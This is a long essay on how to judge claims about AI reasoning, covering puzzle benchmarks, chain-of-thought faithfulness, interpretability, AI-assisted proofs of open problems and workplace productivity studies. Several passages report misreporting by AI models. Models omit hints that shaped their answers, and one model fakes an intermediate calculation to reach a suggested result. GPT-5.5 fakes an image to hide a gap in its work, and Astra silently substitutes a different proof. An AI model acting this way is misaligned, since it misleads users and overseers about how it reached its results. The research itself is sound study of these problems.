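No model could have listed the moves for 15 disks, however well it understood the puzzle. When Lawsen asked for a program to print them, several models nearly always succeeded. He ran few trials, and the program is a standard textbook exercise that a model may have memorized.

Shojaee and colleagues responded by dropping puzzles with more than 12 disks. But answer length does not explain the collapse at eight disks, and Lawsen's revised comment accepts that the models failed well before they reached the output limit. He suggests that the models cut their answers short, and cites a reply in which one broke off "to avoid making this too long". This may explain some failures, but when Shojaee and colleagues checked the moves that the models did write, the first error with eight disks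 typically came after only 40 or 50 moves.

Occasional slips don't explain the collapse either. Suppose a model completes the 31 moves for five disks 95% of the time. At the same error rate per move, it would complete the 255 moves for eight disks about 66% of the time, but the models tested almost never did. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also got through more than 100 moves with 10 disks but failed before the 50th with 12, so it seems to have used a different and worse approach on the larger puzzle. DeepSeek-R1 still collapsed when Shojaee and colleagues made it always pick its most probable token, which removes chance from the output.

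Lawsen was right about another puzzle, the river crossing. Actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. The puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, yet Shojaee and colleagues had marked models wrong for not finding one. They removed these cases and pointed out that models already failed with three pairs, which takes only 11 crossings.

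*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) reports a rerun of both puzzles. Models still had trouble at around eight disks when they had to give only a few moves at a time, which is further evidence that the length of the answer wasn't the main problem. They solved river crossings with more than 100 pairs when a solution existed, but this is less impressive than it sounds because a boat for four can bring any number of pairs across by repeating one pattern.

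Shojaee and colleagues also found that models did no better at the Tower of Hanoi when the prompt explained how to solve it. Critics replied that the models already knew the method. The researchers then tried a less familiar puzzle, in which red and blue checkers swap sides, and again saw no improvement. But their instructions for this puzzle describe a search in which the player tries every legal move and backs up from dead ends. A model that follows them still has to find the solution, so its failure is weak evidence that it cannot carry out steps it has been given.

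Early-2025 models did fail to write out long solutions unaided, but the study did not measure how many moves people can dictate under the same conditions.

### Rules that happen to fit

In 2025 Claas Beger, Melanie Mitchell and colleagues asked AI models and people to state the hidden rules they found in ConceptARC, a set of coloured-grid puzzles like those in the first ARC test, each built around a simple idea such as inside and outside. When the grids were given as text, OpenAI's o3 was about as accurate as people, but its stated rules captured the intended idea much less often, and some relied on surface features that happened to fit the examples. For instance, the text version represents each colour as a digit, so a solver could find a pattern in the digits' numerical values that nobody looking at the colours would see.

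When the grids were presented as images, accuracy fell sharply, but the models often stated the right rule and then failed to apply it. Someone who looked only at accuracy would overestimate the models' grasp of the ideas in the first format and underestimate it with images.

An unintended rule causes errors only on puzzles where its answer differs from that of the intended rule. A bigger problem is that the study assumes a model used the rule it stated.

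### What a chain of thought leaves out

In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice examples with worked solutions in which the right answer was always (A). The models then tended to pick (A) on new questions and to write plausible arguments for it. Biases of this kind lowered accuracy by as much as 36%. The researchers read 426 explanations that supported a biased answer, and only one mentioned the bias.

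Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran a similar test on reasoning models in 2025. They asked each question with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one of the options. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its chain of thought mentioned the hint. Averaged over six kinds of hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%, after a correction for answers that would have switched by chance. Chains of thought that omitted the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so brevity does not explain the omissions.

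These results show that a chain of thought can leave out part of how a model reached its answer. But the written steps may still affect the answer. A model can adopt a professor's answer without writing anything down, but it may need to write out the steps of a long calculation. In 2023, Tamera Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models rely on their written steps by cutting chains of thought short or inserting mistakes. The final answer changed often on some tasks and hardly ever on others.

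In 2025, Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested models with hints that they could use only after several steps of working. The models then had to write out those steps, where a reader could spot them. That December, OpenAI reported that models up to the GPT-5 generation were generally easier to monitor when they reasoned for longer. The figures of 25% and 39% therefore describe two models from early 2025 given easy hints. They don't measure how honest models are in general, and they may not hold for the models of 2026.

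### Tracing the computation itself

Researchers can also study a model's internal activity instead of relying on what it writes. In March 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic published a study of Claude 3.5 Haiku. They built a simplified stand-in for the network out of parts that respond to recognisable concepts, traced how those parts influenced one another, and checked their findings by altering the corresponding activity in the real model.

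Researchers asked a language model to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered "Austin". Tracing showed activity representing Texas between the question and the answer. When the researchers replaced this with activity representing California, the model answered "Sacramento". This showed that the model had used the intermediate step and had not relied only on a memorised link between Dallas and Austin, although there was also a direct path from Dallas to Austin.

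To add 36 and 59, the model used two paths at once. One estimated the sum while the other worked out its last digit, and together they gave 95. When the researchers asked how it had done this, its reply described the method taught in schools, adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1.

In another example, the researchers suggested an answer to the model, as in the experiments with hints. They asked for five times the cosine of 23,423, rounded down, and said that they had got 4 by hand. The model could not calculate the cosine itself. It worked backwards from 4 to find an intermediate value that would give 4, and then presented that value as the result of a calculation.

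These are the most direct observations anyone has made of how a commercial model reaches its answers, but they cover a few short prompts. Lindsey and colleagues said their method gave them a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

Much of the other work on internal computation has a different weakness, which is that it studies only base models. Developers train these models to continue text but not to answer correctly. In *On the Methodological Pitfalls of Evaluating Base LLMs for Reasoning*, Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025) list five representative studies that traced reasoning inside models, all of which used only base models. Textbooks often give wrong answers and then explain why they are wrong, so a base model that continues a question with a wrong answer may be imitating a textbook accurately. Chan and colleagues argue that neither the successes nor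 the failures of base models necessarily carry over to models trained to follow instructions. Their criticism does not apply to Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic had trained as an assistant.

A model could look logical by accident. Researchers have worked out how a base model continues "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a bottle to". It finds the names, suppresses the one that has already occurred twice, and outputs the remaining one, "Mary". The same method would add "C" to both "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are" and "All A are B. All C are B. Therefore, all A are", but only the first conclusion is valid. A model could therefore pass a test made up only of arguments like the first without using logic.

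### People on similar tests

Mirzadeh and colleagues wrote that the results of a schoolchild who really understood mathematics would not vary so much when only the names changed, but they tested no schoolchildren. Around 1980, French researchers told 97 primary-school pupils that a ship was carrying 26 sheep and 10 goats, and asked how old the captain was. 76 of them combined the numbers to produce an age. Pupils learn to expect that every number in a school problem is there to be used, and the models that subtracted the small kiwis may have learned the same thing from similar problems.

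Adults are also swayed by content that should be irrelevant. In the Wason selection task, people see four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other, and must decide which to turn over to test a rule such as "if a card has a D on one side, it has a 3 on the other". The right choice is the D and any card showing a number other than 3, and most people get it wrong. In a 1982 experiment, about three quarters of participants chose correctly when the rule was that anyone drinking beer must be over 19, although the logic is identical. Andrew Lampinen and colleagues gave this task and two others to language models and people, and reported in 2024 that familiar or believable content affected the two groups in broadly similar ways.

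Sometimes a system has to depart from strict logic to answer as people do. *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models* (Morosi, Pantelidou and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models and 313 native speakers of Catalan, English, Italian or Spanish on the same short texts. In one text, Mary has said that Paul will get €50 if he mows the lawn, and he has not mowed it. Logically, she might still have given him the money for something else, but people tend to assume she didn't. In another, Mary says, "If John is hungry, there is pizza in the oven." John isn't hungry, but people conclude the pizza is there anyway.

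People drew both kinds of inference in all four languages. Some models followed the logical definition of "if" perfectly but missed what speakers mean by it, while others applied a single interpretation to everything. Models built for reasoning did no better than the rest. The models included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the problem is not limited to much older systems. Morosi and colleagues excluded people who did badly on simple check questions or reported a language disorder or neurodivergence, so "human-like" here means like an attentive, typical speaker.

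People misreport their reasons too. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Forty percent chose the pair on the far right and 12% chose the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when asked about it, nearly everyone denied that it had influenced them. In a 2005 study, Petter Johansson and colleagues asked people which of two photographed faces they found more attractive, then secretly handed them the other photograph. Most people didn't notice, and many explained a choice they had not made.

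A model's false account of how it added 36 and 59 is therefore not evidence that it reasons differently from a person. But the comparison with people is imperfect, because those participants explained their choices after making them, whereas a model writes its chain of thought before its answer and can use it to reach that answer. Chen and colleagues also didn't test people, so we don't know whether people would have mentioned the professor's hint more than 25% of the time.

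### Why a method today does not fix results tomorrow

These experiments can rule out a method more easily than they can confirm one. If adding an irrelevant clause to a problem changes a model's answer, the model is not using a method that ignores such clauses, but an unchanged answer could come from many different methods.

Even a clear failure belongs to one model in one set-up. In November 2025 Elliot Meyerson and colleagues solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a single mistake. They used a small OpenAI model, told it the rule for choosing the next move, and asked for one move at a time. For each move they collected independent attempts until one option was ahead by a fixed number of votes. If each attempt is right with probability $p$ and the required lead is $k$ votes, the chance of accepting a wrong move is at most

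$$\frac{(1-p)^k}{p^k + (1-p)^k}$$

With $p$ at 99% and a lead of four votes, the chance of error at each step is about one in 96 million, and the whole solution would be right about 99% of the time.

The small model succeeded because people had divided up the task and supplied the rule, not because it had become better at planning. Few tasks divide so neatly. Still, within six months of the reported collapse at eight disks, engineers had used language models to build a system that got past that point.

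Extrapolating from a model's success is no safer than extrapolating from its failure. If a model answered every altered version of the kiwi question correctly, an evaluator could say that it ignores irrelevant clauses in short arithmetic problems, but would still have to test whether it ignores them in a 200-page contract.

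## Claimed solutions to open mathematical problems

Claims to have solved an open mathematical problem are easier to assess than most claims about machine reasoning, because a model has no known solution to memorise and mathematicians can check a proposed proof, whoever or whatever produced it. The first such claim to attract wide attention, in October 2025, was false. Thirteen months later, a mathematician working with an AI model proved the Riemann hypothesis, then the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics.

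### From a literature search to new results

The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of unsolved problems, which another mathematician, Thomas Bloom, tracks on a website. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a vice-president of OpenAI, wrote on X that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems. His colleague Sébastien Bubeck posted a similar claim. GPT-5 had found published papers that already solved the problems. Bloom's site listed a problem as open if he knew of no solution. Marcus reports in *Erdosgate* that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called the claim "embarrassing" and that Bubeck deleted his post. Bubeck later said he was excited about how such tools help researchers find and connect existing work.

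Finding a forgotten solution can save a mathematician a lot of time, especially if the person who wrote it used different terms. But it shows that a model can search the literature, and Weil had presented it as a discovery.

A better-documented claim came in December, when the Swiss mathematician Johannes Schmitt reported that GPT-5 had solved an open problem in algebraic geometry without human help. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5 allegedly solves open math problem without human help*, his paper labels every paragraph as human or AI work and links to the prompts and transcripts. Readers could therefore check who had contributed what, but the paper had not yet been peer reviewed.

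The claimed solutions soon involved more prominent problems. In May 2026 an AI disproved an Erdős conjecture that had been open for 80 years, as the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede mention in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. In July Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude Fable 5 had found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture of 1939, according to CzechCrunch's *Geniální matematik to udělal znovu*.

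A counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture is unusually easy to check. The conjecture says that if a certain determinant, which measures how a polynomial map stretches space near each point, is the same non-zero number everywhere, then another polynomial map can undo the first. A map that meets this condition but sends two different points to the same place refutes the conjecture, and anyone with algebra software can verify that.

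Announced successes don't give a success rate, because researchers seldom announce failed attempts. Epoch AI's FrontierMath Erdős comes closer to giving one, because its 68 open problems were set in advance. AI solved two of them in the run with a fixed budget.

### Navier–Stokes and the dispute over credit

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for a solution to each of seven Millennium Prize Problems. One concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. It asks whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can break down, meaning that the speed somewhere grows without limit in a finite time. Under the official rules, a proof that a flow can break down under a smooth outside force also counts as a solution. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that its agents had proved that this kind of breakdown can happen.

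According to Port in *Matemaatika kuulsaimaid miljonipreemiaid ei taha mitte keegi*, about 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours while a few mathematicians coordinated them without contributing their own expertise. If every agent ran the whole time, they worked a total of 880,000 hours, or about a century of continuous work.

On the same day, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University published proofs that some related fluid equations break down under a smooth force. Buckmaster describes OpenAI's work differently. He says the company first told him that it had simply given its model the problem statement. By his account, it then emerged that a team had been involved, had set the model easier problems first, and had begun after word of his progress reached OpenAI. He also alleged that Bubeck pressed him to drop Alpöge as a co-author because Alpöge worked at Anthropic. Bubeck called the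 allegations "false and inflammatory", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*.

Outsiders can't determine what people said in those conversations. But the 88 hours cover the whole effort only if OpenAI's team did not already know which approach was promising. Buckmaster credits the approach of using an outside force to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had developed it over several years.

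### What a formal proof establishes

OpenAI released its Navier–Stokes proof as a paper and in Lean, a programming language for writing mathematics precisely enough for a computer to check every step. Most of Lean helps people write proofs, and a small part, the kernel, checks the resulting steps against basic rules of logic.

Mathematicians wanted such checks long before language models existed. In 1998 Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof that no way of packing equal spheres is denser than a grocer's stack of oranges. Twelve referees spent four years checking it and said they were 99% sure it was correct. Hales then organised a formal version of the proof, which took from 2003 to 2014, as Xataka recounts in *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es*.

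A formal check covers only the argument in the file. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave OpenAI's Astra a wrong proof that $x^3 - x^2 - x + 1$ is never negative when $x \geq -1$, and asked it to write the argument in Lean. The statement is true, but the proof factorised the expression as $(x-1)(x+1)^2$ instead of $(x-1)^2(x+1)$. Astra wrote a correct proof without mentioning the change, so the file passed even though the original argument was wrong.

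Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes work. One lemma in the paper controls the first $m$ derivatives of a solution by using $m+4$ derivatives of the input. The closest theorem in the Lean code needs $m+5$, so it proves less. They do not claim that the paper is wrong, and they accept that the code establishes the theorem, but they want referees to read the paper as they would any other. They also prove that translating mathematical prose faithfully is, in general, harder than the halting problem, which is deciding whether any given program will ever stop. That result covers every possible text, but a specialist can still compare one paper with its code.

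In October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a *Quanta Magazine* report that counted 377 results and said most came from a single prompt. Step-by-step guidance from an expert cannot explain a result that took one prompt, though people still chose the problems and decided what to publish. In November Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London pointed out that nobody had yet run the full set of tests on many of these results. CzechCrunch reports that critics had already found mismatched statements or extra assumptions in some of OpenAI's Lean proofs. The 377 results are therefore claims, many of which may well be correct.

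### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which for complex numbers $s$ with real part above 1 is

$$\zeta(s) = \sum_{n=1}^{\infty} \frac{1}{n^s}$$

Mathematicians extend the Riemann zeta function to every complex number except 1. It equals zero at $-2, -4, -6$ and so on. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all its other zeros have real part ½.

These zeros govern how far the prime numbers stray from their expected frequency. Write $\pi(x)$ for the number of primes up to $x$ and $\mathrm{li}(x)$ for a standard estimate of that number. If the hypothesis is true, then for all $x$ above 2,657

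$$|\pi(x) - \mathrm{li}(x)| < \frac{\sqrt{x}\,\ln x}{8\pi}$$

There are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the formula guarantees that the estimate is off by less than 1.1 million. The actual error is about 38,000, according to Freedom Bunker's *Did Claude Just Solve Math’s Most Famous Problem?* (2026). Mathematicians could already count the primes up to a trillion, but a proof extends the guarantee to numbers far too large for such a count.

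OpenAI's October results included the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which is weaker than the Riemann hypothesis and states that the zeros all lie at least some fixed distance from the line where the real part is 1. Jonathan Keating of Oxford had never expected to see even that proved in his lifetime. He told the Hindustan Times, in *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge*, that the proof of the weaker statement combined many ideas people had already toyed with, and that the proof of the full hypothesis was "several orders of magnitude more shocking".

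Alpöge released that proof on 20 November, with a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean but no conventional paper. He said it also covered the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which makes the same claim about a family of related functions. The next day, two organisations endorsed a joint statement certifying that "both the statement and the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis are correct", as quoted by Mint (2026). They were the Lean Focused Research Organization, a non-profit that develops Lean, and the Mathlib Initiative, which supports Lean's shared library of mathematics.

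Eight days before the announcement, Buzzard had published four questions to ask about any AI-generated proof in Lean. The checkers answered all of them.

1. **Is the formal statement the intended one?** Alpöge used the statement already in Mathlib, the shared library. It says that if $\zeta(s) = 0$, and $s$ is neither 1 nor a negative even integer, then the real part of $s$ is ½. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had described this work more than a year earlier, so nobody had adjusted the statement to suit the proof.
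2. **Does the code compile?** Compiling means that Lean processes every file without an error. All 175,187 files compiled, and dozens of people obtained the same result. A rebuild on an isolated machine matched the original proof file in every one of its 61.5 billion bytes, according to ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann*.
3. **Does it prove that statement?** A file can redefine a term so that something trivial looks like a famous theorem. Two independent programs compared the theorem in Alpöge's code with the one in Mathlib and found that they matched. The proof also relied only on Lean's three standard axioms. An unfinished step would have appeared as an additional one.
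4. **Does it exploit a fault in the checker?** Lean has had bugs. Programmers have therefore written versions of its kernel in several languages, since a bug in one is unlikely to appear in another, Hindustan Times explains. Several such checkers accepted the proof. Two of them come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect argument. The checkers worked from an inert export, so malicious code in the original files could not interfere.

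A proof posted the same day shows how much these checks add. Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft proof of the generalised hypothesis, written by Alessandro Masullo without AI. Another mathematician had already been reading it for months. Torres records that about eight hours after posting it, Vakil added that several people using AI models had reported problems in it.

The Clay Institute has not decided whether to award its prize to Alpöge. Its president, Martin Bridson, said that "the rules of the prize were drawn up in a pre-AI era", according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The rules require publication in a qualifying outlet, general acceptance by mathematicians and a wait of at least two years, so the delay does not mean the institute doubts the proof.

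Many reports said the proof was 250,000 pages long. Alpöge had claimed in his note that a written version "hit 250,000+ pages", but on 23 November he said this was a joke and apologised. Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle* reports that he also wrote that "the Lean is full of garbage obviously, but compiles". Neither remark withdrew the proof, although some readers took them that way. In December, Forshaw's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* (2026), published in The Week, still gave the page count as fact.

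The 17 million lines were also a poor measure of difficulty. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again using Claude, released a version of about 76,000 lines, less than half a per cent of the original. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo checked it and found no errors, according to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026).

### How much the model did, and at what cost

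The Lean checks establish a theorem but do not show how Alpöge and Claude found it. The main evidence for that is Alpöge's note. He had been thinking about the problem since he was a student, and he began with a 1969 argument by Sergei Stepanov. Stepanov proved a similar statement in a simpler setting, where polynomials take the place of whole numbers. His method uses derivatives to find how many times over a polynomial equals zero at a point, but whole numbers have no derivative.

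Alpöge says he guided Claude to a promising substitute, a chain of transformations called theta lifts. Claude then suggested a chain of about $\sqrt{X}$ steps for a sum over primes up to $X$. In the passage that thezvi quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge says that there were tens of such surprises and that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

If that is accurate, Claude worked under a leading specialist's direction and supplied ideas the specialist had not had. But Alpöge has a conflict of interest. He works for the company that sells Claude, and his note appeared the day after the company's shares began trading. He also admitted in a footnote that he was no expert in the parts Claude had worked out, and that his description of them, drawn from a machine-written summary, "might make zero sense".

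Complete transcripts, like those Schmitt linked to, would help, but an experiment would help more. Anthropic could give the same version of Claude the problem alone, without the hint about Stepanov, and see how far it got with the same computing budget. Anthropic would have to keep the published proof away from the model.

Port puts the computing cost of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run at $10 million or more, and ENTER.CO gives a reported figure of $15 million. Ten million dollars would employ a hundred mathematicians for a year at $100,000 each. They would probably not have solved the problem, but at that price AI is not yet a cheap substitute for them. Press accounts of the Riemann proof mention six weeks of work with an unreleased version of Claude but give no cost.

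### Proof without understanding

No one yet fully understands the proof. James Maynard, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician at Oxford, told the BBC he was "super excited" that the problem was solved but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that the proof came from AI. Terence Tao was harsher, saying that "we've learned almost nothing mathematically from what they did", according to The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics*.

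De Toffoli and Duede write that, for most of history, people could prove a theorem only by grasping the ideas that make it true, and that other mathematicians could then go through the argument themselves rather than take it on trust. They conclude that a proof should be something people can understand and share, and that a file only a computer can follow does not meet that standard.

This is a good account of what mathematicians want from a proof, but it doesn't cast doubt on the theorem or show that finding the argument took no reasoning. Their point about trust is also weaker than it appears, because anyone with a large enough computer can run the checkers without relying on Alpöge or Anthropic.

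The lack of understanding may be temporary. Rubinstein, with help from several AI models, has written a 265-page account of the ideas, but it still omits the proofs of some intermediate results. If mathematicians complete it, De Toffoli and Duede's objection will no longer apply to this proof. Until then, the claim that AI has explained why the hypothesis is true goes beyond what anyone has demonstrated.

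### Superintelligence and driving

Elon Musk responded to the proof by declaring that superintelligence had arrived and welcoming the world to the "Singularity". Yann LeCun replied that "we still don't have level-5 autonomous driving", although most 17-year-olds can learn to drive in 20 hours of practice (NDTV, 2026). A level-5 car can drive itself anywhere, in any conditions a human driver could manage. LeCun added that no robot comes close to what an eight-year-old can do without training.

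LeCun is right that proving a theorem in number theory is little evidence of an ability to drive. Musk inferred general superiority from one domain, as commentators did after Deep Blue's victory. But LeCun's comparison is not entirely fair, because a 17-year-old who learns to drive in 20 hours already has 17 years of experience of seeing and moving. Waymo's driverless taxis also operate in some places. More importantly, failure at driving does not make the mathematics less impressive. The two men were arguing about the word "superintelligence", and neither offered a test for it.

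The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky made a more precise claim in a post that thezvi quotes, writing that the methods should generalise to "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test". Mathematics offers unusually good tests. Lean can check whether a step in a proof is valid as many times as needed, while a chemist may wait weeks for an experiment. Even in mathematics, though, definitely testing a result required Buzzard's four separate checks. Yudkowsky's prediction is plausible for tasks with similarly exact and quick checks, such as some kinds of programming, but a proof in number theory doesn't measure how well AI performs those tasks.

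The mathematician Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, thinks people will remember this as the moment they realised that AI had overtaken humans in mathematics. That may be right for finding proofs of well-defined statements. But mathematicians also decide which questions are worth asking and invent the concepts needed to ask them, and the 2026 results are much weaker evidence about those abilities.

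### Which doubts the results refute

Alain Connes, a Fields Medallist, said in 2000 that the Millennium Prize Problems were "totally inaccessible to computers", according to Mint's *AI’s mathematics blitz pushes science into strange new territory*. His claim is no longer defensible, even if a person guided the computer. Simon and Newell's prediction of an important new theorem has come true on the strictest reading, about 60 years late. Tao, who had also underestimated progress on FrontierMath, reportedly still thought in October that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis was unlikely before 2050.

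The results also refute the claim that language models can only reproduce solutions from their training data, because nobody had proved the Riemann hypothesis before. The proof draws on decades of published number theory, but a human proof would too.

LeCun's argument about multiplying errors also holds up poorly. One independent checker accepted 1,484,729 definitions and theorems in Alpöge's code, according to IlSoftware.it's *Una delle prove matematiche più importanti di sempre passa il controllo*. If each had a one-in-a-million chance of containing an uncorrected error, all of them would be correct only about 23% of the time. Claude probably made many mistakes, but Lean could reject them before they spread. So a system built around a language model can produce an extremely long and correct argument, at least when something reliable checks each step.

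Doubts remain about how models reason without such a checker. Mathematicians can trust the Riemann proof without knowing how Claude arrived at it, so the proof can't resolve Melanie Mitchell's concern about answers that are hard to verify.

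## Results from real work

Test scores show how well a system answers prepared questions. At work, someone also has to explain the task, check the answer and fit it into a larger product. Researchers have used field experiments, freelance projects and company records to study whether AI helps under those conditions. Most of the evidence comes from programming, because programmers adopted language models early and their tools record nearly every change they make.

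### Two trials of experienced programmers

Early trials suggested large gains. One found a 56% speed-up, but its task was to write a very basic web server, and models had probably seen many similar programs in training. Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, studied real work instead in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025).

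The 16 programmers they recruited had worked for an average of five years on large open-source projects, whose code anyone may read and improve. Each listed repairs and new features that the project needed, 246 in all, which took about two hours on average. The researchers then randomly allowed or banned AI for each task. The programmers had defined the tasks beforehand, so AI could not seem to help merely because they split a job into more pieces. When they could use AI, they mostly chose Cursor Pro, a code editor with AI built in, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. The effect of AI is

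$$S = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\text{time with AI allowed}]}{\mathbb{E}[\text{time with AI banned}]} - 1$$

Before starting, the programmers expected AI to cut the time their tasks took by 24%. Afterwards, they believed it had cut the time by 20%. But tasks took 19% longer when they could use AI. Specialists in economics and machine learning had predicted time savings of 39% and 38% respectively. The size of the slowdown is uncertain because there were so few programmers, and the confidence interval runs from 2% to 39%. But even a 2% slowdown is far from the 20% saving the programmers believed they had made, so people's impressions of their own speed are poor evidence of how much AI helps.

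A model can do well on tests and still slow an expert down. Suppose a task takes time $T$ by hand, and prompting the model and checking its work takes time $c$. The model's work is usable with probability $p$, and otherwise the programmer does the task by hand after all. The expected time with AI is

$$c + (1-p)T$$

which is less than $T$ only if $p > c/T$. If a two-hour task needs an hour of prompting and checking, and the model succeeds 40% of the time, the average is 132 minutes, or 10% longer than without AI. The programmers in the trial knew their code well, so they worked quickly by hand, and their projects had strict standards, so they had to check carefully.

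A newcomer might gain from the same model. Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) combined three company trials covering 4,867 programmers and found that those with an AI assistant completed 26% more tasks, with larger gains for the less experienced. As Becker and colleagues point out, counts of output can rise without more work getting done, but larger gains for less experienced programmers are what we would expect from the arithmetic.

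Becker and colleagues warned that their result might not hold in other settings or for later models. In August 2025, METR began a second trial with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones (METR, 2026). With AI, tasks took 18% less time for the returning group and 4% less for the new one, though both confidence intervals include zero. METR thinks the true savings were probably larger, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of the participants surveyed had withheld tasks they did not want to risk doing without AI. One finished none of the tasks for which METR had banned AI. The 19% slowdown therefore describes early 2025, and METR has no reliable figure to replace it.

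Other methods don't require recruiting people to work without AI, but they measure something different. METR (2026) estimated from transcripts of seven of its technical staff that an AI coding tool made them 1.5 to 13 times as fast on the tasks they used it for. It called this a soft upper bound on the real gain. People give AI the tasks that suit it, including some they would otherwise have skipped. METR's (2026) survey of 349 technical workers therefore asked how much more value they produced, as well as how much time they saved. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard that would have taken far longer by hand, but might not have thought it worth building without AI.

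### From written code to released software

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 programmers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. They compared programmers who adopted AI tools with similar programmers who had not, and counted commits, which are saved sets of changes. Commits rose by 40% with tools that complete a line of code, by 140% once programmers also had agents that work interactively, and by 180% once they also had agents that work alone.

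The amount of software released to users grew far less than the amount of code. According to MIT Sloan, the programmers started 50% more projects and released 30% more software. For the latest tools, Quartz (2026) reports 741% more lines of code but 20% more releases. Demirer and colleagues also found moderately more new apps in four app marketplaces, but no increase in total use.

They attribute the drop to human bottlenecks. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort is 0.25, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. A standard economic formula shows how tight such a limit can be. Let $A$ be the AI's contribution and $H$ the people's, both starting at 1, and for illustration give them equal weight. Output is then

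$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}A^{-3} + \tfrac{1}{2}H^{-3}\right)^{-1/3}$$

where the exponent $-3$ is $1 - 1/0.25$. If $A$ rises by 180% and $H$ stays the same, output rises by 24%. Even an unlimited $A$ would raise it by only 26%. If this is roughly right, a much better coding model would hardly increase releases until people changed their own part of the work, so the modest rise in releases is weak evidence about how well models reason. The study also wasn't randomised, and programmers may adopt a new tool just as they start a busy project.

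Code review is one such bottleneck. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) examines a company with a mandate to double output. Its programmers propose code changes in pull requests, which colleagues review before merging. AI-written requests took 20% longer than others to get from the first human review to merging. The share of requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by an AI rose from about 19% to 84%.

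The company merged AI-written code changes as often as others, even though the AI-written ones were larger. This is not good evidence of quality, because reviewers did not keep to the same standard and the company kept pace partly by letting some work bypass human review. Counting the faults found later would be a better test.

### Complete freelance projects

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, tested AI agents on complete freelance projects. Agents are models that can use tools and carry out many steps on their own. Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* describes the 240 projects, which include 3D models, animation and architectural drawings. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. The agent gets the client's brief and files, and three evaluators compare its work with the professional's. A project counts as automated if most of the evaluators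 think a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least as good as the professional's.

The best agent automated 2.5% of projects when the index came out in October 2025. By July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and GPT-5.5 at 6.3%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The Decoder had earlier reported 16.1% for Fable 5, when evaluators had scored only 218 of its projects.

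Some of the rise may come from a better harness. The first agents could spend up to $30 on each project. Later ones could spend $50, or $150 for the more expensive Fable 5, and could revise their work after a second agent criticised it. The results also depend on who judges the work. An AI judge tried by the Center for AI Safety passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, nearly three times as many as human evaluators did. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom missing from its 3D model, and a judge had to open the model to catch this.

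Each project comes with a brief and files, so missing information or slow colleagues can't explain most of the failures. Not all of the failures are failures of reasoning, though. About 46% of the early agents' failed projects were of poor quality, 36% were incomplete and 18% had faulty files, with some projects counted more than once. The tasks that were hard for the models also weren't always the ones that take people longest. Transcribing music is fairly quick for a professional, but the models failed at it, while they finished some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours.

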